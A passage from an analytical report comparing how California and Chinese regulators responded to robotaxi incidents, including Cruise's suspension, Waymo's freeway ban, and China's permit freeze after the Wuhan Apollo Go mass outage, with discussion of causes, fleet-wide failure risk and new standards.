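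The crash involved a car running under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might react in the same dangerous way. It did not extend that reasoning to other companies. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the order applied only to Cruise, although Waymo also had permission to run driverless cars in the city. Limiting the order to Cruise was easier to justify because half of the DMV's grounds concerned the company's own conduct.

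Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States. General Motors ended funding for Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, 413 days after the order. It had invested about $10 billion, according to the digest of Zhai's article. A later paper from the California State Assembly still lists Cruise as having lost both permits.

### Waymo, November 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, and recalled almost 4,000 vehicles. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents, in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July after updating its software.

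The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. A spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones. The DMV said this happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures in May.

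News reports of the order do not cite a section of the law, but the wording matches Section 228.22 of the rules that the California DMV adopted in April. That section lets the DMV immediately restrict a deployment permit, including by type of road, when it finds an imminent hazard. The DMV announced these targeted restrictions in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) on 28 April, the day before Bloomberg reported China's freeze. They allowed the DMV to act more narrowly than it had against Cruise. Waymo's cars could keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

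To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Under Section 228.22, the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that Waymo has fixed the deficiencies. The DMV has given no timetable.

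Under the same rules, a company has five days after receiving an immediate restriction to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, its deadline to request a hearing was the 16th. The public learned of the order only on the 17th, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV confirmed the order by email that day. California was therefore less open about Waymo than about Cruise, though it confirmed and explained the order when reporters asked.

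Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere in the United States while it reviewed its performance, although the DMV has no authority outside California. In its public statement, the company said it was working with officials to resume the rides and did not mention a challenge.

| | China, 2024–25 | China, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fears for drivers' jobs | Apollo Go outage | Car dragged a pedestrian; Cruise showed officials an incomplete video | Cars entered freeway construction zones |
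| What stopped | New permits | New L4 permits | All of Cruise's driverless cars in California | Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways |
| Official announcement | None known | Of the safety review, but not of the permit halt | Same day | Six days later, after a press report |
| Condition for return | Unknown | Never published; permits returned after the review | Correct the deficiencies | Show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles |
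| Length | Several months | About three months | Never lifted | No end date |

### Stopping growth or stopping cars

A permit freeze like China's keeps new cars off the road but leaves existing ones running, whereas California's orders took cars out of service or off certain roads. The closest Chinese equivalent to the Cruise suspension is the Wuhan shutdown, so in 2026 China combined a nationwide measure with one against a single company.

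The best reason for a nationwide measure is that other companies' cars may have the same weakness. Baidu had not commented on the cause of the Wuhan outage when Bloomberg reported the freeze, and officials may not have known whether a rival's fleet could fail in the same way. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Gioino called this probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. The company and the trigger were different, but again many cars stopped and other people had to deal with them. Gioino reports that the city held a hearing and Waymo updated its software, but mentions no suspension.

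Even if all companies share a fault, a freeze on permits may remove less risk than it seems to. Suppose three companies each run 1,000 cars and add 100 a month. After a three-month freeze, 3,000 cars are still on the road. If the regulator suspends one company and lets the other two grow, 2,600 are on the road after the same period. With five such companies, the freeze leaves 5,000 cars and suspending one company leaves 5,200. If only one company has the fault, suspending it removes every faulty car, while a freeze leaves its 1,000 cars running and holds back companies that have done nothing wrong.

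The main benefit of a freeze is therefore that it gives officials time to inspect the other fleets before they grow, but it also delays companies that have had no failure of their own. Tony Han of WeRide had this problem in mind when he asked for tighter limits on weaker companies.

California has not faced this problem on the same scale. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo is the only self-driving company with a deployment permit, so an order against Waymo covered nearly all the public driverless service on the state's freeways. If several large companies were operating there, the DMV would have to decide whether to investigate the others too.

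It could do so without ordering any company to stop, by changing the rules for all of them. The rules adopted in April require every company with a deployment permit for L4 cars to report each quarter on cars that became stuck on the road. They also require companies to explain how their driverless cars will cope if the communication link fails. Such rules apply to every fleet, but they take longer to write than an order to stop.

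Companies can more easily contest an order that states facts. Cruise could have disputed the DMV's account of the video, and Waymo can submit data on how its cars behave near construction zones. Chinese companies had no published order to challenge. California's protections are limited, however, because requesting a hearing does not put a company's cars back on the road, and the law firm Covington (2026) points out that the new rules do not define "unreasonable risk", one of the grounds for revoking a permit.

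A short nationwide pause was defensible while officials did not know whether the fault was Baidu's alone. Keeping the terms secret is harder to defend, because the pause would have protected the public just as well if the ministries had published what companies needed to fix and when they could expect a decision.

### Safety, jobs and the race with the United States

Safety is the best-supported explanation for the 2026 freeze. The official summary of the 14 April meeting and Bloomberg's sources pointed to safety failures. A Bamboo Works column, republished by FT中文网 as *China's robotaxi race hits a safety pause*, likewise presented the outage, the Zhuzhou accident and the reported pause as signs of a shift in focus from expansion to safety.

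Bloomberg's broader explanation was that Beijing was trying to balance safety concerns and public anger over jobs lost to AI against its wish to build up Chinese companies in the self-driving race with the United States. This was Bloomberg's own analysis, not attributed to its sources.

The evidence that job fears played a part is much stronger for the first freeze. Bloomberg attributed that halt to the protests in Wuhan, and Caixin's digest links the slowdown to the public argument over drivers' livelihoods. In 2026 the official summary did not mention jobs, and the ministries met two weeks after a technical failure. Job fears may still have made officials more cautious, since another outage would have given critics of robotaxis a second complaint.

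Rivalry with the United States may explain why officials kept the freeze short and left most existing services running. It cannot explain why they stopped permits, because a freeze slows Chinese companies down. Han told investors in May that officials had given assurances of support, which fits the rivalry explanation, though he had an obvious interest in reporting good news.

XPeng's October permit in Guangzhou, issued after the freeze, also suggests that protecting drivers' jobs was not the main aim, because it gave the city's taxi drivers another competitor.

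## What caused the outage, and did the official response address it?

Safety concerns best explain the freeze. Whether it made robotaxis safer depends on what went wrong in Wuhan, which neither Baidu nor the city has publicly explained. The freeze limited how many cars a second failure could stop. Later rules address some of the likely weaknesses, though officials had begun work on the most important rule before the outage. There is no public evidence that the inspections found the original fault.

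### The findings Wuhan promised

In a notice on 1 April, police made a preliminary judgement that a "system failure" had caused the outage and said the investigation was continuing. According to FintecDaily, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters on 2 April that the authorities were looking for the root cause and would publish their conclusions and the corrections Baidu had made.

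The cause of the outage does not appear to be public. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed. A 27 November analysis by 虎嗅网 mentions months of corrections in Wuhan but gives no cause. The city may know more than it has published, since it let Apollo Go's cars back onto some of its roads.

Apollo Go's user terms of 18 August list network faults, communication failures, hacking and power cuts among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. The list is too general to show what caused the March outage.

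### A lost link, or an order to stop?

The most common account is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. In July, 凤凰网 wrote, without naming a source, that communication between the cars and the cloud platform had broken down, which triggered minimal-risk stops. In August, 凤凰网科技, relaying another outlet, also blamed a fault in the cloud system.

Passengers' accounts offer some support for a network problem, since a recorded message in one car and a customer service agent both gave that explanation. But both explanations came from Baidu and may have been guesses or standard phrases. The screen in one passenger's car showed only a driving system abnormality.

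If there was a connection fault, it was probably at Baidu's end and not in the mobile network. That passenger's SOS call went through within seconds, so the car's connection was still working, unless the SOS button used a separate line. 凤凰网科技 reported that the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's SOS calls, and he rang the hotline more than 20 times from his phone before anyone answered.

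Carscoops, citing an unnamed source, reported instead that Baidu engineers had sent the cars a command to stop and collect data on the spot. It did not say why the engineers wanted the data or whether they realised that the cars would stop in live traffic. The same article puts the number of stopped cars at about 200, twice the minimum given by the traffic police officer, but elsewhere refers to "dozens".

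Either a command to stop or a server fault would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time while their doors and screens kept working. Both accounts could be true if engineers noticed a fault and then told the affected cars to stop and record what was happening.

A lost connection is the more likely cause, because several reports and the explanations given to passengers point to it, while the claim that an engineer sent a stop command comes from one anonymous source. But the evidence is thin, and the two causes need different fixes. If the cars stopped because they lost contact, Baidu needs to change what a car does when it loses its connection. That change would not help if an engineer stopped the cars with a valid command. In that case, Baidu needs to limit who can send commands to the whole fleet and test such commands on a few cars first.

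### How one fault stops many cars

A robotaxi steers and brakes using its own sensors and computer, but it also depends on shared fleet systems that assign trips, update maps and let staff watch the cars and help them remotely. Under Shanghai's draft revision of its testing rules, a car without a safety officer on board must be able to accept guidance from a remote platform when it can't continue by itself, and its operator must have a backup control link.

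Baidu has not published how its own cars respond to a lost connection. If the account in 凤凰网 is right, the failure would have gone roughly like this:

1. A shared server stops answering, or the connection to it fails.
2. Each car stops receiving the messages it expects. After a set time, its software treats the loss as a fault or concludes that the car has left its design conditions, which can include a network connection.
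3. The car begins a minimal-risk stop. Because the other cars run the same software, they reach the same decision at nearly the same time.
4. Remote staff try to move the cars, but they need the connection that has just failed.
5. The cars stay where they are until the connection returns or someone reaches them.

Apollo Go had experienced problems with shared systems before. In August 2024 it suspended service because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily, a month after several of its cars stopped in the street in Wuhan and held up traffic.

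The risk of a fault in a shared server is easy to miss in ordinary safety statistics. Suppose a company runs 500 cars, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down in any given hour. The company can expect one breakdown every two hours, which a small rescue team can handle. The chance of 100 separate breakdowns in the same hour is practically zero. But one server fault can stop 100 cars at once, and millions of kilometres of good driving are little evidence of how likely that is.

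Most of the Wuhan fleet does not seem to have stopped. This may be partly because Baidu had divided its cars among several servers or software versions and the fault reached only one group. Reports from that night place the stopped cars in Wuhan, which suggests that the problem did not affect all the systems that Apollo Go's cities share.

### When a safe stop becomes dangerous

Stopping is often the right response when a single robotaxi has a fault. A car with unreliable cameras or steering is more dangerous moving than stopped, and other drivers can usually get around it. But stopping creates a new danger when dozens of cars do it together, according to the Chinese technology site 36Kr, cited in 전자신문's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026).

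The danger of a stopped robotaxi depends largely on the road. Passengers can get out and walk away on a quiet street, but on an elevated ring road they may have to cross fast traffic to reach a narrow edge with no pavement. Drivers coming up behind do not expect a stationary car in the fast lane. Two cars that stop side by side can block most of a carriageway, and the queue behind them delays the police and recovery crews.

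Rescue also takes much longer. If a company has 20 crews and each needs half an hour to reach and clear a car, 100 cars take five rounds, and the last passengers wait two hours before a crew sets out towards them. Traffic jams would make the wait longer. A company with enough crews for its normal breakdowns could still have far too few on a night like 31 March.

Remote staff face the same problem. The *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list of Chinese rules on the site NewlyPossible.org, records that Shanghai's final testing rules normally require one remote safety officer per car but let the city approve as few as one for every three. At that ratio, if a whole fleet stopped at once, each officer could have three cars of worried passengers to deal with, even if the connection still worked.

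The cars may not have needed to stop in their lanes. If they had lost only their connection, their sensors and onboard computers should still have worked, and they could have driven to a hard shoulder or the next exit. Either Baidu had designed them to stop where they were, or the fault also affected something they needed for driving. Shanghai's draft revision requires cars to be able to change lanes as part of a minimal-risk stop, which would help on any road with a shoulder.

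Letting a car keep driving without a connection also has risks. Staff cannot see what it is doing, and if a cyberattack or a bad software update caused the outage, a moving car could do more harm than a stationary one. A sensible compromise would be for the car to drive slowly to the nearest safe place, unless it detects a fault in its own driving system.

### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's stoppage during San Francisco's December 2025 power cut shows that a fleet can fail in this way without a fault in the company's servers. The Shanghai news outlet The Paper quoted an industry insider who explained that stoppage as a minimal-risk response and thought the Wuhan cars had probably also reacted to something unexpected. The insider added that local rules required L4 cars to have such a response. FintecDaily repeated the insider's remarks.

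In San Francisco, many of the cars met dark traffic lights at the same time, and because they ran similar software, many reacted in similar ways. Human drivers there had to cope with the dark lights too. In Wuhan, on the more common account, Baidu's cars had a problem that other drivers on the ring road could not see. A human taxi driver would not have stopped just because a dispatch office had gone offline.

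This difference affects what an inspector should look for. Backup servers might have prevented the Wuhan outage, but they would not have restored power to San Francisco's traffic lights. To cope with a power cut, the cars need to handle junctions where the lights are out, and the company needs enough remote staff to answer many requests at once. In both cities, though, one event affected many cars that would have seemed safe in individual tests.

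### What a freeze can do about it

Suppose a company has 500 cars that all depend on one server and plans to have 1,000 in three months. If the server fails then, a freeze on new permits would mean that 500 cars stop instead of 1,000. But the freeze would not help the passengers in those 500 cars or make the server less likely to fail.

The expected number of stopped cars depends as much on the chance of a server failure as on the size of the fleet. If that chance is 2% a month and the fleet grows steadily from 500 to 1,000 cars over three months, an average of 750 cars are exposed, and the expected number of stopped cars is 45 (2% of 750 for each month). Freezing the fleet at 500 lowers this to 30. Letting the fleet grow but halving the chance of a failure lowers it to 22.5, so in this example a repair that makes the server twice as reliable does more than a freeze without any repair.

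The company could also split the 500 cars evenly among five servers that fail independently. Each failure would then stop 100 cars, but failures would happen more often. If each server were as reliable as the original, the same number of cars would stop on average, but rescue crews would face several manageable failures instead of one very large one.

A freeze is useful even when nobody knows the cause, because officials can impose it immediately, while a repair has to wait for a diagnosis. The benefit could also be greater than in the example, because twice as many stopped cars can cause more than twice the disruption if the extra cars block the remaining lanes.

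A freeze also gives a company that needs permits for hundreds of new cars a strong reason to answer inspectors' questions quickly and fix the problems they find. But this pressure works best on companies that are growing fast. For Baidu, the halt to its largest Chinese service was probably a stronger incentive than any delay to new permits.

These benefits depend on the inspection. If officials lifted the freeze without finding the weakness, companies could add the delayed cars within months, and exposure would be as high as if there had been no freeze.

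### What the inspectors looked at

The ministries have published only an outline of the self-inspection they ordered on 14 April, without a checklist. It is therefore unclear whether cities asked companies the most relevant questions, such as what a car does when it loses its connection or how many cars one server can stop.

Neither the ministries nor the cities appear to have published the results, but some changes are visible, mostly in the cars and in new local rules.

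| Place | What changed after the outage | Known connection to the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | Apollo Go returned to a few outer districts and was still road-testing in November | Followed corrections whose details are unpublished |
| Shenzhen and Dongguan | Apollo Go cars reappeared from late May with brighter livery and a safety card | None stated |
| Jiangmen | Revised rules from 25 September require at least one remote safety officer per three cars | None stated |
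| Chongqing | A law in force since 1 November covers remote safety officers, software updates and data recording | None stated |
| Shanghai | Rules in force since 30 October require staff to go to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes | None stated |

The changes to Apollo Go's cars in Guangdong were modest. 王 reported large areas of blue-green paint and a card showing passengers how to find and use the emergency door release and the escape hammer. These could help someone trapped in a stationary car but would not prevent the car from stopping on a bridge. Baidu may also have changed its software without announcing it.

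Shanghai's rule deals more directly with what went wrong in Wuhan. The city's undated draft gave companies two hours to send staff to a driverless car that could not move. The final version, summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, cut this to 15 minutes. The Wuhan outage may have prompted the change, but the summary does not give a reason. The new limit applies to each car, so a company with 100 stuck cars would need a very large rescue team to meet it.

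Shanghai's draft also required companies to stop their activities after any incident that "causes social impact", report it within 24 hours and send the city an analysis within five days. An outage like Wuhan's would qualify. The analysis would give officials an early account of the cause, but the draft did not require anyone to publish it.

Chongqing's law and Jiangmen's rules may have been in preparation long before the outage. Cities were revising their rules throughout 2026, and Shenzhen's Pingshan district issued its own for driverless testing and paid pilots on 23 April, nine days after the ministries' meeting. These documents show that local governments were paying attention to remote supervision, but they are weak evidence that the self-inspection caused the change.

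*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* also lists a year-long check on vehicle quality that four national agencies began in late August. Inspectors will examine whether carmakers have adequately tested their automated driving functions, whether cloud platforms have proper security, and whether companies keep complete logs for investigations. This check addresses the suspected fault more directly than most of the local measures do, although servers with proper security can still fail.

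### The three-level evaluation

At the 14 April meeting, the departments also promised a three-level system for evaluating how mature and safe self-driving technology is. Internet Info Agency names the levels as national, local and company, but does not explain what each would do. Plausibly, companies would test their own systems, cities would check the results before issuing permits, and the ministries would set the criteria.

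The system still seems to have been unfinished in September. On the 10th, nine central agencies issued a plan for the car industry up to 2030. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the plan calls for mechanisms to assess the "technical maturity and safety" of automated driving, which is almost the same wording as in April. The new system is therefore unlikely to have decided which companies could get permits in July.

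A useful evaluation would have to test fleets as well as individual cars. On a closed site, an inspector could cut the connection to 20 cars at once and see where they stop and how long staff take to recover them. Neither the April summary nor the September plan, as the list describes it, mentions such a test.

### A standard that was already on its way

China's first mandatory safety standard for L3 and L4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, contains the most relevant new requirement. 王 described a version that its drafters completed on 16 June. That version allowed remote assistance but did not let a car rely on it for driving. If the connection became unstable or remote help failed, the car had to respond reasonably using its own system, such as by making a minimal-risk stop. While moving, the car could leave automated mode only to enter a safe state, such as a controlled stop.

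The standard's history began before the Wuhan outage, though the clause can look like a response to it. 王 describes the clause with 趴窝, the slang word for a breakdown that the Chinese press used for the outage.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | China issues a voluntary standard, GB/T 44721-2024 |
| 2025 | MIIT has a technical committee start work on a mandatory one |
| February 2026 | MIIT publishes a draft for comment |
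| 31 March 2026 | Apollo Go cars stop in Wuhan |
| 16 June 2026 | Drafters complete the version for approval |
| 30 July 2026 | The national standards authorities approve it |
| 1 July 2027 | The standard is due to take effect |

The 2025 start comes from MIIT's announcement, as reprinted by 法治网 (2026), the website of China's *Legal Daily*. FintecDaily dates the comment draft to February. On 26 March, five days before the outage, the regulatory news site IGARR (2026) described a standard that already covered L3 and L4 cars and included safety files and tests. IGARR called the standard "published", but it was evidently describing the draft.

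The clause's basic idea is older still. An excerpt in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) shows that the voluntary standard already required "reasonable control strategies" when a car left its design conditions or was about to. It also had a chapter on what the system must do when it can no longer drive normally. If a car's design conditions included a network connection, the standard would already have called for a reasonable response to losing it.

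The Wuhan outage did not start the project, and the general duty to respond safely was at least two years old in 2026, but the outage may still have influenced the wording. Comparing the February and June drafts would be the best test. If only the June draft mentions lost connections, the outage probably prompted the addition. 王 and 凤凰网 describe only the June draft, so their accounts cannot settle this.

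The outage may also have had little to do with the parts of the Chinese standard that match international rules. China led work on a United Nations regulation for automated driving that was approved in June 2026. According to MIIT's announcement, carried by the regional news site 内蒙古新闻网 (2026), the Chinese standard's core requirements are consistent with the UN regulation's but more detailed.

The larger change is in legal force. Xiao and Ge (2026) point out in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that the voluntary standard was not binding. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes the new standard as a legally binding minimum for market access.

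### Would the standard prevent another Wuhan?

According to the most common account of the outage, Baidu's cars lost their connection and, without remote help, stopped. They may therefore have already done roughly what the clause requires. If the standard accepts any controlled stop as a reasonable response, a fleet could meet it and still block a ring road.

Another requirement in MIIT's announcement, as relayed by 内蒙古新闻网, could be more useful. An automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver and must not put other road users at unreasonable risk. A competent taxi driver who lost contact with the office would keep driving, or at least leave the fast lane before stopping. A car that stops on a bridge because it lost its connection should therefore fail this requirement.

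How well the standard addresses the outage depends largely on its tests. 内蒙古新闻网 reports that inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file for the product. An outside laboratory will then test the system in simulation, on a closed site and on public roads. TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance. But MIIT's summary does not mention a limit on how many cars one fault may stop, or a test in which several cars lose their connection together. If the full standard has no such test either, testers will assess each car by its own behaviour and could miss the danger of a whole fleet doing the same thing.

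The standard may also not apply to every robotaxi at first. It sets conditions for product approval, but robotaxis in testing or trial service run on temporary plates. How soon they must comply may depend on whether each city adopts the standard for testing and trial service.

The standard's start date also leaves a gap. Permits began to return in July 2026, almost a year before the standard takes effect, and companies can add cars in the meantime wherever cities approve them. MIIT said it would prepare companies for the new requirements, strengthen product approval and develop a supporting standard for exchanging data on safety incidents, 新华网 reported. Exchanging this data could help companies learn from each other's outages, which is hard while the cause of Baidu's remains unpublished.

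Another safety document, a police standard on how self-driving cars should behave in traffic during tests and trial service, took effect on 1 July 2026, soon after the review ended. The Ministry of Public Security had issued it on 28 February, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, so it cannot have been a response to the Wuhan outage either.

### The draft traffic law

On 25 August, China's national legislature held its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law. The draft has 170 articles, nine of them on self-driving cars. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* attributes the draft to the outage. That is doubtful, because most of the draft concerns ordinary traffic, and if the outage had prompted it, the legislature would have had to prepare all of it in under five months. The outage may have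 influenced the nine articles on self-driving cars, but the summary contains no evidence that it did.

According to the *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial companion to the Chinese text, Article 96 would require manufacturers to prove that their cars obey traffic rules and to prevent the automated system from starting outside its design conditions. Article 97 would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while the system was driving, unless the company could prove that the system had nothing to do with them.

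Article 98 would let police retrieve a car's data after a crash. This could have helped in Wuhan, where other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars. Courts can already require an operator to hand over complete driving records if they need them to establish the cause of a crash, under guidance the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September (summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*). A lawsuit by a driver who hit a stationary Apollo Go car might therefore reveal details that neither Baidu nor the city has released.

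Article 101 of the draft law is the most relevant to future freezes. It would let the authorities suspend or prohibit the use of an automated system, or require a recall or repair, after a joint risk assessment. This would give them a published legal basis for acting against a dangerous fault in cars already on the road. The *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* does not mention a power to halt new permits nationwide, so a ministry might still need an unpublished instruction to repeat the April measure. The public could comment on the draft until 26 September, and the law was still pending in late November.
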